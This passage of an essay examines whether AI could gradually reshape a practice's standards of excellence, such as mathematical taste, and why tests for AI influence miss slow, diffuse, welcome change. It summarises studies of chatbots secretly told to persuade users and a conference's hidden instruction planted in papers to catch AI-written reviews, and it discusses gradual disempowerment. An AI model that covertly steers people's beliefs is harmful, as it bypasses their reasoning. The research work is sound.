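Go also keeps people's work separate from the engines'. Professionals compete for titles against one another, and spectators follow human rivalries, so the best human player is still a champion even though a program on his own computer can beat him. But an AI's theorem enters the same literature as a mathematician's, and its novel can sit on the same shelf as a novelist's. Language models can also explain their choices in words, which Go engines can't. A player who sees only an engine's score for a move has to find the reason herself and may notice that she hasn't found one. A student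 who asks a language model why one proof is more beautiful than another will get a fluent answer, but she can't test it the way a Go player can test a move, by playing out the game.

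## Why do tests for influence miss slow, scattered and welcome changes?

Researchers could date the change in Go because players had kept records of games from before the engines, and an engine can rate any move in them. Most practices have no comparable records or ratings, so a change in their standards would have to show up in the tests researchers generally use for AI influence. These tests require a baseline of people's views before the AI acted, a comparison group the AI did not reach, an identifiable act such as a conversation, and some sign that the influence was unwelcome. If a change is slow, people forget their earlier views. If it comes from many small sources and reaches everyone, there is no comparison group and no single act to examine. If people like the result, they don't complain, so there is no sign that the influence was unwelcome.

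*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) had all four. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had been secretly instructed to favour one side, while a control group read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards everyone rated the belief again and decided whether to commit money. The researchers could also search each conversation for manipulative tactics, which they consider harmful in themselves because such tactics bypass people's reasoning. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used these tactics did not reliably predict how much people changed.

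The imagined AI mathematician would pass this test easily. Suppose mathematicians rated the beauty of some old theorems on Monday, read the AI's papers all week and rated the theorems again on Friday. Any real change would be tiny, and the papers would contain only correct proofs.

### Forgetting where the standard used to be

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem in how biologists assess changes in fish abundance. He called it "shifting baselines". As he recalls in The Solutions Journal, each generation takes the world it first sees as its baseline and ignores earlier baselines. A young biologist may notice every decline during her own career and still not know how many fish there were a century ago.

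*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* gives an example from Arraial do Cabo, Brazil. Among older fishers who used beach seines, a kind of net, 73 per cent recognised that people had overfished one species of shark. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare there. The community could lose this knowledge without any fisher changing their mind.

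The pattern is common. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive their environment. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear age difference. For fish and other depleted resources, they had it in 22 of 23, although researchers in that field may not have published studies that found no age difference. Some older people may also remember the past as better than it was.

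An independent record can help separate a change in the world from a change in the people judging it. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared written accounts of wet and dry years in northern China between 1470 and 1900 with evidence from tree rings. The two agreed better when the researchers scored each year's tree rings against a window of 20 to 40 years instead of the whole period. The chroniclers had apparently judged droughts by what their own generation had lived through. The agreement was weak to begin with and the improvement was modest, but the researchers could not have looked for this effect without the tree rings.

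Past standards of mathematical beauty are hard to recover. Old theorems survive unchanged, but few people recorded how beautiful they found them, and hardly anyone used a scale that a later generation could reuse. The comparison with fisheries is also limited, because fewer fish is plainly a loss, whereas a community that has forgotten its old standard may have replaced it with a better one.

### How steady are experts' ratings?

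A community could keep its own record by having people rate the same works, called anchor items, at intervals. If the ratings change, something about the raters or their situation has changed. But experts' ratings also change for no lasting reason.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how much researchers' ratings of the same idea change over time. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas, and later to rate seven more. One idea, taken from a recent published paper close to the participant's field, appeared both times without the participants' knowledge. The median gap between the ratings was 23 days. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general drift, although the paper's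 title says there was.

The ratings were noisy, however. Their test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the person's view had really changed, and few gradual changes in taste would be that large.

Averaging over many people reduces the noise. If the same people rate one anchor item twice, the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average drift of d points is roughly

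n = 7.85 × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of individual changes, about 2.2 points in the data from Zhang and colleagues. The figure 7.85 comes from the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 80 per cent chance of detection. Suppose a community's rating of an anchor item drifts by 0.1 points a year.

| Years between ratings | Total drift | Raters needed if the same people return | Raters needed each time if they are different people |
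|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3,900 | 9,500 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 160 | 380 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 40 | 95 |

After ten years, 40 people are enough, provided somebody kept the original item and ratings and the same 40 people still take part. The last column is rougher because it assumes that single ratings vary by about 2.5 points from person to person, as the study's figures imply.

The baseline matters as much as the number of raters. If those 40 people rated the item every year and the community compared each result only with the year before, each comparison would have about a 6 per cent chance of showing a significant change, compared with 5 per cent if there were no drift. Comparing the tenth year's ratings with the first year's would probably reveal the drift.

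Turnover undermines a test that requires the same people to return. In the earlier model, in which beginners replace retiring practitioners, about a third of the original raters would have left after ten years. The rest would be a misleading sample, because nobody in that model ever changes their mind. Suppose that AI-taught newcomers rate the anchor item two points higher than everyone else. After ten years they make up about 20 per cent of the community, so its average rating has risen by 0.4 points, but the original raters who remain show no drift. To detect the rise, the community would have to sample about 600 current members at each date.

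### When the comparison group disappears

A comparison group could make up for a missing baseline, but only if some people remain outside the AI's influence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, struggled to find such people even when studying a much simpler question, whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. It randomly assigned each of the programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI, but many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

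METR concluded that its results probably understated the benefit of AI, because the people and tasks that gained most were missing. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people more likely to refuse to take part. A study of standards would also miss the people most affected, and it would have trouble finding a comparison group free of AI's influence. A programmer can work without AI for an afternoon, but a mathematician who never uses it still reads colleagues who do, referees their papers and teaches their students.

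This indirect exposure makes the AI's influence look smaller than it is. If the AI shifts its users' ratings by 0.5 points, and the users' work then shifts everyone else's ratings by 0.4 in the same direction, the two groups differ by only 0.1. Once the groups have fully converged, comparing them reveals no difference, even if the whole community's ratings have changed a lot.

### Why definitions of manipulation don't fit

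Many tests look for manipulation, so their results depend on how the researchers define it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organises the definitions around incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The AI mathematician could have an incentive to change people, as the example with two qualities showed, but might never act on it.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. One proposed test is whether the system would adapt its behaviour to keep its influence over people. An AI that simply proves the best theorems it can would not adapt in this way, so it would rightly count as having no intent to influence people, even though its work would still change the community's standard of excellence.

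Influence is covert when people are unaware of how an AI is trying to change them. The AI mathematician publishes openly under its own name and isn't trying to change its readers. They may well be unaware that their taste is changing, but so were many painters who learnt from Turner. If the definition were broadened to include this kind of unawareness, it would cover most of education.

An act usually counts as harming people if they would have been better off without it. To apply this test to a canon, we would have to compare it with the standard people would have reached without AI, which nobody can observe. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that the baseline is unclear even for a recommender system, since without it users might have seen random posts, the newest posts or a competitor's choices. The legal threshold is also high, and a slightly different sense of beauty would hardly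 meet it. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm".

Some researchers would avoid these difficulties by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. A tutoring program that chooses exercises to improve a student's mathematics would then count as manipulative, and the test would still miss influence that nobody intended.

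### Why approval is a poor alarm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people whether they approve of a change once it has happened. An advantage of this test is that it relies on people's own values instead of a researcher's. For a change in standards, though, it is circular, because practitioners would judge the new standard by that same standard. Their approval may still matter, but a test that flags only changes people disapprove of may never flag this kind.

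People also approve of some AI behaviour that could work against their own values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or script their personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such effects received more approval than average. The ratings record only immediate reactions, and some users may sincerely want an AI to decide for them.

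People may accept an unwanted change even when they know about it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Readers thought writers were more opinionated and more competent when they had used AI, among other differences. The writers objected to many of these distortions, yet they preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning of them. When the researchers trained models to reduce the distortions, writers accepted less of the models' text.

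People also cannot reliably say how much an AI has influenced them. In one experiment by Glickman and Sharot, participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving right, and saw estimates from several algorithms. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the accurate algorithm improved their estimates by as much as the biased one skewed them.

### Does slow influence add up to anything?

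Existing tests may find little influence because they miss slow changes, or because little is happening. The largest field experiment on slow persuasion by a chatbot supports the second explanation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people who used it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

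Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to a shift of 1 percentage point in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Other participants used an ordinary version of the chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

Users of the covert chatbot were also a little more likely to think that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect the persuasion too, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes, and auditors can compare its answers over time.

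These results should lower anyone's estimate of how much hidden arguments can persuade people. They are weaker evidence about how an AI could change a canon, partly because the chatbot rarely delivered its argument. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Mathematicians, by contrast, read an AI's theorems deliberately, not because they came up in a conversation about something else.

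However, scarcity doesn't explain everything. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for persuasion went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. This is evidence against small doses simply adding up, although we can infer little from a difference of about one conversation about the effect of the thousands of examples a practitioner sees in a career.

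The weekly surveys are also too imprecise to show whether the influence kept growing. If it had grown steadily to 0.034 over eight weeks, it would have been about 0.017 after four, and the standard errors of the weekly estimates were at least that large. Even with a baseline, a randomly chosen comparison group and a known instruction, the experiment could barely detect the total effect and could not show whether it was still growing.

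Examples may also work differently from arguments. A user can think of objections to an argument for a policy she dislikes, but a picture or a theorem gives her nothing to object to. In Cutting's experiment, brief glimpses of paintings over a term seem to have shifted students' preferences. In a much shorter experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed people portraits of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which depicted white men. Afterwards, when asked which person in a set of photographs was most likely to be a financial manager, they picked a white man more often, while people who had seen abstract patterns did not.

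Writing assistants fall between argument and example, since they supply words that the user then adopts. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which biased autocomplete moved writers' opinions towards the AI's position, as it had in the study by Jakesch and colleagues. But these effects appeared within a single session in which everyone had to write about the chosen issue. The experiments share the weakness of the single open conversation, because they guarantee an exposure that people might not get in ordinary life.

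A community's standards can change without anyone being persuaded, when newcomers with different standards replace older members. Velez and colleagues followed the same adults for eight weeks, which is the right way to find out whether an AI changes people's minds, but such a study would miss changes caused by turnover.

### Designs that could detect such changes

Anchor items are the easiest remedy, and Zhang and colleagues used one to check whether an AI system had improved at choosing research ideas. They tuned the system using a first round of ratings, and participants then rated its newly chosen ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But participants also raised their ratings of an unchanged human idea by 0.44 points. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea, the system's apparent improvement disappeared.

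Ratings of a single anchor item can't show whether a standard has changed or raters have become more generous overall, so a community would do better to use contrasting pairs. In the example of two qualities, suppose one old theorem scores 9 on A and 5 on B, and another scores 6 and 8. If the weight on A rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the first theorem gains 0.6 points on the second. If raters become kinder to everything, the gap stays the same. With noise like that in the Duke study, and independent errors for the two theorems, detecting the 0.6-point change would take about 220 people who rated both theorems at both dates. If the change were spread evenly over twenty years, the gap would change by only 0.03 points a year, and detecting one year's change would take about 86,000 people.

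More pairs would reduce the numbers, as long as raters' errors on different works are mostly independent. A theorem can also gain real importance after the first rating, so a higher rating twenty years later might reflect what people have since built on it. More pairs would protect against this too, and works with long-settled consequences make safer anchors than recent ones. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of change in the relative importance that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity over three weeks, but that is a very short time for such a change to appear.

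Another design would keep a panel of practitioners away from AI work and have them rate the same anchors as everyone else. This looks unrealistic over many years, because few people would agree to it and those who did would be unusual. A mathematician who avoided every AI theorem would also soon be ignorant of her own field. If her taste then differed from her colleagues', it might be because they had learnt something she had not.

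A shorter separation is more practical, especially among beginners. A university could randomly assign students to two versions of the same course, one with AI-made examples and one with human-made examples, and then have everyone rate unfamiliar work without help. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 310 students per group if they rated a single work before and after the course, or about 31 per group if they rated ten works and the errors were independent. METR is considering similar remedies for its own study, including shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and assigning each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. A one-term course would show whether the examples can change taste, but not whether the change lasts or spreads.

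The best opportunity to measure AI's influence on whole communities comes when they adopt it at different times. Suppose several journals agree to introduce AI reviewing in a random order, a few each year, and their editors and reviewers rate the same anchor items throughout. If ratings rise by 0.6 points at the journals that have started and by 0.2 at those still waiting, the estimated effect is 0.4 points. The rise at the waiting journals shows what would have happened without AI reviewing, including any unrelated change in taste.

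This estimate is too low if reviewers at the waiting journals already read AI-assisted work elsewhere, so the journals should come from fields that have little contact with one another. The comparison also ends when the last journal adopts the system. Communities using this design therefore have to collect their first ratings before adoption begins, when they have no cause for concern yet. In mathematics, a first survey in 2027 would be too late to record standards from before the AI proofs of 2026, but it could still come before most of the students who learn from those proofs become referees.

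## Which of the four routes is hardest to recognise as influence?

Teaching is probably the hardest of the four routes to recognise as influence, and judging the easiest. Examples and reputation fall between them, but the evidence does not show which of the two is harder to recognise.

| Route | Time to a visible effect | Separate choices that carry it | Do practitioners welcome it? | Is there a named decision to review? | Evidence that AI changes standards this way |
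|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Decades, if it works through turnover | Very many, mostly private | Mostly | Hardly ever | Good for habits and opinions, almost none for later judgments of quality |
| Examples | Months for volume, years for taste | Very many, mostly public | Partly | Rarely | Good for style, moderate for taste |
| Reputation | Months for fame, unknown for taste | Many | The results more than the authority | For the achievement, not for the deference | Good among people, very little for AI |
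| Judging | One round of reviewing | Few if an institution adopts AI, many if reviewers do | Partly | Usually | Good for how AI reviews differ, weak for lasting change |

Teaching's rating for speed comes from the earlier model of turnover, in which the share of practitioners who hold the AI's standards never grows by more than 2.4 percentage points a year. The change happens through small, private choices, such as a student asking for help with a proof. Students have good reason to welcome the help, since they often do better on later tests. Somebody could review a university's decision to adopt an AI tutor, but they would probably look at test results, and the tutor's taste would show later, in thousands of conversations.

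A tutor could also influence a standard by preventing it from changing. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that language models could preserve current norms, because they learn from existing work, reproduce it worldwide and so shape the data for later models. If a field's taste would otherwise have changed, anchor items would show no drift, and people would mistake the AI's influence for ordinary stability.

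Examples are easier to notice, because people can count AI posts or songs, and a single striking work can become famous. In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) credits the move with spurring novelty and quality in human Go. But the study it relies on, by Shin and colleagues, measured professional play as a whole, and corner play changed only when players could run a strong engine themselves. Nobody can say how much Move 37 changed players' judgment, even though it is the best-known move an AI has played.

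An AI's reputation is easy to see. Mathematicians know which systems produced the results of 2026, and many have publicly disputed what those results should count for. But nobody records the step from trusting an AI about what is true to trusting it about what is important. A mathematician who takes up a problem because an AI called it deep has no reason to write that down, and may not remember it.

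Judging leaves the best records. A conference announces a policy, appoints reviewers and stores their scores. ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers could discover that AI reviewers there wrote more about reproducibility and less about clarity.

### Private use spoils the record

Judging keeps that advantage only if people know which judgments came from an AI. At ICML 2026, some reviewers agreed not to use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked whether they kept to this. The organisers put an instruction in the file of every submitted paper, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer who had kept to the agreement was very unlikely to use both. The check identified 506 reviewers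 who had broken the agreement in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference. Some of them were reviewing as a condition of submitting papers, and the organisers rejected those papers, 497 in all.

The trap caught only reviewers who gave the file to an AI and pasted in the answer. In the anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, more than a fifth of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. Pangram's detector classed only 52.2 per cent of reviews written under the ban as human-written. These figures count different things, and the ban exempted grammar checkers, which may contain a language model. Still, the figures differ so much that the organisers could not have said how much AI judging took place at the conference, even though they had forbidden it to many reviewers.

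Respondents to the survey broadly accepted AI help with polishing a review but were warier of letting AI assess a paper. A conference can't easily enforce that boundary, because Saha and colleagues found that detectors have trouble with polished reviews. Reviewers who used AI also tended to say that it saved time and improved their reviews. When reviewers use AI privately, judging looks much more like teaching, because many people make small, welcome choices that nobody else sees.

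The public record also has gaps. Sharma and colleagues had only final scores, because the review website overwrites a reviewer's original score if it changes after discussion. They could also see few rejected papers from NeurIPS and ICML. They found that the senior reviewers who summarise a paper's reviews were more likely to recommend acceptance when they used AI, even given the same scores. An audit of only the first set of reviewers would have missed this.

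### How one preference could travel through several routes

Suppose a popular AI tutor slightly prefers papers that leave out the author's failed attempts. Papers that include them are equally good, and at first half of all papers leave them out. The tutor suggests cutting failed attempts a little more often than adding them, so 52.4 per cent of its pupils' submissions now omit them. An AI reviewer with the same preference accepts 26.2 per cent of these papers and 23.8 per cent of the rest, so 54.8 per cent of accepted papers omit failed attempts. The next group of authors models its drafts on the accepted papers, so it starts from 54.8 per cent instead of 50 before going to the same tutor.

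The tutor and the reviewer each raise the ratio of papers without the passage to papers with it by 10%. Because of imitation, the next round starts at the new ratio.

| What operates | Papers omitting failures, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor and reviewer, no imitation | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Reviewer and imitation | 52% | 62% | 72% |
| Tutor, reviewer and imitation | 55% | 72% | 87% |

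An auditor would need about 6,900 papers from the tutor's pupils, and as many from other people, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference of 2.4 percentage points between them. Testing the reviewer would take about 5,200 papers of each kind. If she found either effect, she could reasonably call it too small to matter. If she studied how authors use accepted papers, she would find no preference, because authors copy what succeeds, as they did before AI. Yet without that imitation the share would have stayed at 55 per cent. To see the whole effect, she would have to follow the same feature of papers from tutoring to acceptance and back, for several rounds.

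The example assumes that every author imitates accepted work. If many authors kept to the original mix, growth would soon stop, as it did in the earlier example of a journal with a small bias.

Nobody seems to have traced a preference around such a loop in a real community, but *LLM-REVal* simulated part of one. Its AI systems revised and resubmitted rejected papers for up to six rounds. When an AI reworded 40 per cent of a human-written paper while keeping its content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the 6 needed for acceptance. The rewording also made the papers' style more like that of AI-written papers. The AI reviewers also scored papers about the failures and risks of AI models 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers on new methods that had received the same scores from human reviewers.

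Authors in such a loop would have reason to be grateful. Papers revised in response to AI reviews scored about 0.3 points higher. Part of that gain was real, since human checkers found the revisions had fixed 81 of 174 problems that rewriting could address. The simulation doesn't show whether real authors would also learn to avoid writing about failures.

Weak influences can combine in another way, through people and an AI learning from one another. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who are estimating some unknown quantity. An AI learns from their opinions and reports back, and each person treats its report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of that person's own opinion. If there are N − 1 people, the AI gives each person's view a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's view a weight λ₂ (where 1 means as much trust as in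 one's own view), then the group becomes confident in a false answer whenever

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, raising both weights from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the left side from 0.81 to 1.21, and the outcome changes from everybody eventually finding the truth to nobody finding it. An auditor who studied one user's trust in the AI could hardly tell 0.09 from 0.11.

The theorem applies to questions with a true answer, and questions of taste may not have one. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so a large population does not automatically cross the threshold. Their evidence from real conversations with GPT models is mixed. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after some new versions came out and stayed lower, but in other cases it rose over time.

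### The case against this order

A fast change can also escape notice if everybody gains from it. The topics ICLR reviews discussed shifted in only a few years, but authors and reviewers had little to complain about, and researchers found the shift only by sorting thousands of comments. This suggests that influence through judging isn't easy to recognise unless somebody has a reason to look, even when its effects appear quickly and there is a public record.

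Teaching can also be much faster than the table suggests. In Go, established professionals learned from the engines, and their corner play converged within about four years. Teaching takes decades only when the change depends on beginners replacing their elders. A similar change among novelists might be just as fast but much harder to see, because novelists have no equivalent of a recorded corner pattern.

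Slow changes give people time to resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises theories of gradual AI risk for including feedback that strengthens a trend but not feedback that opposes it. As examples of such opposition, he points to the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would leave some communities less affected than others.

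His objection applies to the example of the failed attempts, which has no opposing force. Suppose authors get bored with the common style, so that the ratio falls by 1 per cent in the next round for each percentage point the style's share is above 50. The share then settles at about 67 per cent instead of climbing towards 100. The style has still gained, but the older one survives and could come back into fashion.

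Rival schools could provide a stronger check. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) simulates how people's use of AI affects a culture's ability to keep building on its past. AI that brings quick gains can displace slower, exploratory work and reduce the variety that later innovation needs. Competition between groups can favour using AI more sparingly, but only if the boundaries between groups are strong. Mathematicians in different countries read the same papers and can use the same tutor, so the boundaries between them may be too weak.

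Resistance also needs people who know what they have lost. Luddites and screenwriters could name the threat to their livelihoods, but a student who has never learnt the older taste in proofs doesn't know there is anything to protest about. This is the best reason to rank teaching as the hardest route to recognise, at least when it works through beginners. But a route can be hard to recognise without being strong. If there is almost no evidence for it, it might be hard to recognise because it is subtle or because it has very little effect.

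### Is this gradual disempowerment?

One of the theories that Jedlička criticises is "gradual disempowerment", the argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through small advances in AI, without any sudden takeover. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) thinks the loss of influence over culture is the most dangerous of the three because it is "self-concealing". People notice when they can't find work, but they would judge a change in culture by preferences that culture itself forms. For the same reason, practitioners' approval is a poor way to detect that a standard has changed.

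Sahoo describes AI displacing people as makers of cultural works, as selectors of them, and as partners with whom people work out their values. These roles correspond roughly to examples, judging and teaching. Sahoo considers the displacement of partners, including mentors, the most profound, which fits the order proposed here. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* reports a similar division by Brinkmann and colleagues, who say that machines are changing how cultural variety arises, how people pass it on and which parts survive. Neither scheme treats reputation as a separate route, although an AI that never taught or reviewed anybody could still affect which problems mathematicians consider important.

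Sahoo's account differs in two larger ways. Sahoo emphasises speed, arguing that AI produces new cultural forms faster than societies can develop defences against harmful ones, whereas teaching is hard to recognise because it works slowly. Sahoo also defines memetic capture to include people's inability to recognise it. This makes the claim difficult to test, because a lack of complaints would be consistent with either a captured culture or a healthy one.

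Sahoo proposes an index of human influence to make the loss visible. It combines people's share of the attention that cultural works receive, their share of decisions about what others see, the time they spend with one another instead of with AI, and the diversity of AI output. The index would detect a flood of AI novels. But if an AI taught most young mathematicians while people still wrote and refereed every paper, people's shares of attention and decisions would stay at their maximum. The measure of time would fall, but this wouldn't show whether the AI tutor's taste differed from a human teacher's.

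Under the proposal, regulators must investigate when any part of the index falls by more than a set number of points within twelve months. If the limit were five points, a part that fell two points a year could lose forty points in twenty years without triggering an investigation.

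## How can improvement in a practice's standards be told from capture?

A community that noticed its standards changing would still have to decide whether the change was bad, since every living practice revises its standards. But the people who know enough to judge a revision usually judge it by the new standard they learned from it.

A standard has been captured when it changes because the change suits the AI's strengths or position, and the practice's own reasons do not support the change. Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose mathematicians come to value complete classifications because an AI produces so many, and then find that classifications explain things that short proofs never did. The AI's position caused the change, but the standard still improved, partly by luck. Or suppose a charismatic professor persuades mathematicians to admire needless abstraction. Their standard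 has got worse, but no AI has captured it. A community therefore has to ask both why its standard changed and whether the practice's own reasons support the new one.

### Could a dominant AI be right by definition?

Grietzer's view that sincere attempts at excellence partly define a practice's ultimate norms makes it harder to ask what reasons support a new standard. In a note to his essay in The Gradient, he distinguishes the claim that excellent work is the best influence on what practitioners do next, which he considers mainly causal, from the claim that it is the best influence on how they judge, which he considers principally "true by definition".

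Grietzer's view needs some standard besides success at spreading, because he allows for "anti-excellence" that is good at spreading itself, and nobody could recognise it without such a standard. On a strong reading of Grietzer, capture would be impossible. If an AI made most of the attempts in a field, and all of them were sincere, whatever standard resulted would be how the practice had developed. But Grietzer qualifies his claim with "partly", so he doesn't go that far.

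In *Narrative and the Rationality of Mathematical Practice* (2011), the philosopher David Corfield gives a reason to resist the strong reading. He imagines that mathematicians will reverse their verdict every ten generations on whether he or a rival understood their subject better, which he would find depressing. He also imagines an angel telling him that something in the human brain will always lead people astray in his field, however much they seem to be approaching the truth. Permanent agreement with him would then be no comfort, because he wants his descendants "to be right about it". Anyone who shares that hope can't accept that whatever later mathematicians admire is excellent by definition.

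### Explaining the old mistakes

MacIntyre tests for progress by checking whether a new view can explain what went wrong with the old one. *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2012; first published in 1977) starts with people whose understanding of their own situation collapses, such as a man who believed his employers valued him highly and is suddenly fired. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis. To resolve it, the man needs a new story that explains both how he could reasonably have believed what he did and how it misled him so badly, according to a passage Corfield quotes in a blog post, *More about MacIntyre* (2006).

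MacIntyre applies the same idea to crafts and sciences. A craft's standards have authority because they remedy the defects of earlier ones. In *Lakatos and MacIntyre on Incommensurability and the Rationality of Theory-change*, Miner explains how this permits a rational choice between theories that share no decisive criteria. The old theory has to fail by its own standards, and the new one has to explain why.

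The mathematician of year twenty, who finds a classification more beautiful than her teachers did, could make a case of this kind. Her teachers wanted to understand why certain exceptions kept turning up, which a complete classification explains and their short proofs didn't. She can also explain their taste, since people who can't keep several hundred cases in mind will naturally associate depth with brevity. If all this is true, her standard is better than theirs by their own criteria.

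But someone could also tell the story of those twenty years so that she admires classifications because an AI that was good at them supplied most of what she read. Both stories explain her taste. MacIntyre would have us choose the better one, but he accepts that people's ideas of what makes an account better will also change unpredictably.

Miner also points out that opponents of a theory will say it has failed while its defenders speak of temporary setbacks, and it is unclear who decides. He describes a second difficulty, "cheap success", in which a theory meets its own easy criteria while a better theory fails to meet its harder ones. A standard that an AI can satisfy every week has this advantage over one that people satisfy once in ten years. Other critics say that MacIntyre's theory depends on the standards of his own tradition and so cannot escape relativism, an objection that *In defense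 of the rationality of traditions* (2015) rejects.

A slow change poses a separate difficulty because it may never cause a crisis. If the weight on classifications rises by a hundredth a year, nothing fails badly enough for anyone to demand an explanation.

### Good judges and the test of time

David Hume thought that beauty exists only in the mind that contemplates it, but that some judgments of beauty are still better than others. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he appeals to the shared verdict of good critics, who have sound sense, fine perception, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says the same about a taste of iron. People laugh at both until somebody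 empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

A poem contains nothing like the key in Hume's wine barrel, which proved the tasters right, so Hume relies on time and distance. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable, but posterity and foreigners will see his faults. Homer, however, pleased people in Athens and Rome and still pleased people in Paris and London two thousand years later.

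This test works because later and foreign readers do not share the original fashion. A dominant AI could remove that independence by teaching readers everywhere and supplying much of what they read. Practice raises a similar problem, because a critic who has spent twenty years reading AI-made novels has trained only in the taste that is in question.

Hume also noticed that critics use the same words of praise but mean different things by them. Everyone applauds elegance and simplicity in writing, but they disagree about which works have these qualities. A community could therefore keep the same wording in its criteria for a century and come to apply it to quite different work.

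### Shared values and open criticism

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists share at least five values (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) but can weigh or apply them differently and so reasonably choose different theories. Shared values would therefore be grounds for faulting a community that stopped caring about accuracy, but they would help much less in judging one that came to care a little more about scope and a little less about simplicity.

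Miner borrows a possible answer from the philosopher Ernan McMullin. Science has two lasting goals, predictive accuracy and explanatory power, and qualities such as coherence and fertility are means to those goals. A community could then ask whether the new weights it gives these qualities serve the goals better. Mathematicians have no goal they can check as easily as prediction, but Corfield quotes several who say their aim is understanding. William Thurston, for example, found that colleagues wanted to learn his ways of thinking more than his proof of an important special case of a famous conjecture. He also thought that few mathematicians still understood foliations, which divide a space into layers, as well as specialists once had. If understanding is the goal, such a loss counts against a field even while it proves more theorems.

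The philosopher Helen Longino looks at the community instead of the standard. She argues that objectivity requires public places for criticism, members who respond to it, public standards that critics can appeal to, and intellectual authority that doesn't simply follow power. A mathematics dominated by one AI could keep its journals, debates and written criteria and still fall short on the last condition, if most referees, editors and students consulted that AI before making up their minds. Longino's conditions help to show whether a community would listen to an objection, but they can't guarantee that anyone still has the taste to raise one.

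### Preferences that adapt

In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster discusses people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes beyond his reach are sour. Elster distinguishes these adaptive preferences from preferences that people change deliberately or through experience. One useful sign is whether the preference reverses. If the fox wants the grapes again as soon as he can reach them, he didn't stop wanting them because he had learnt something about grapes.

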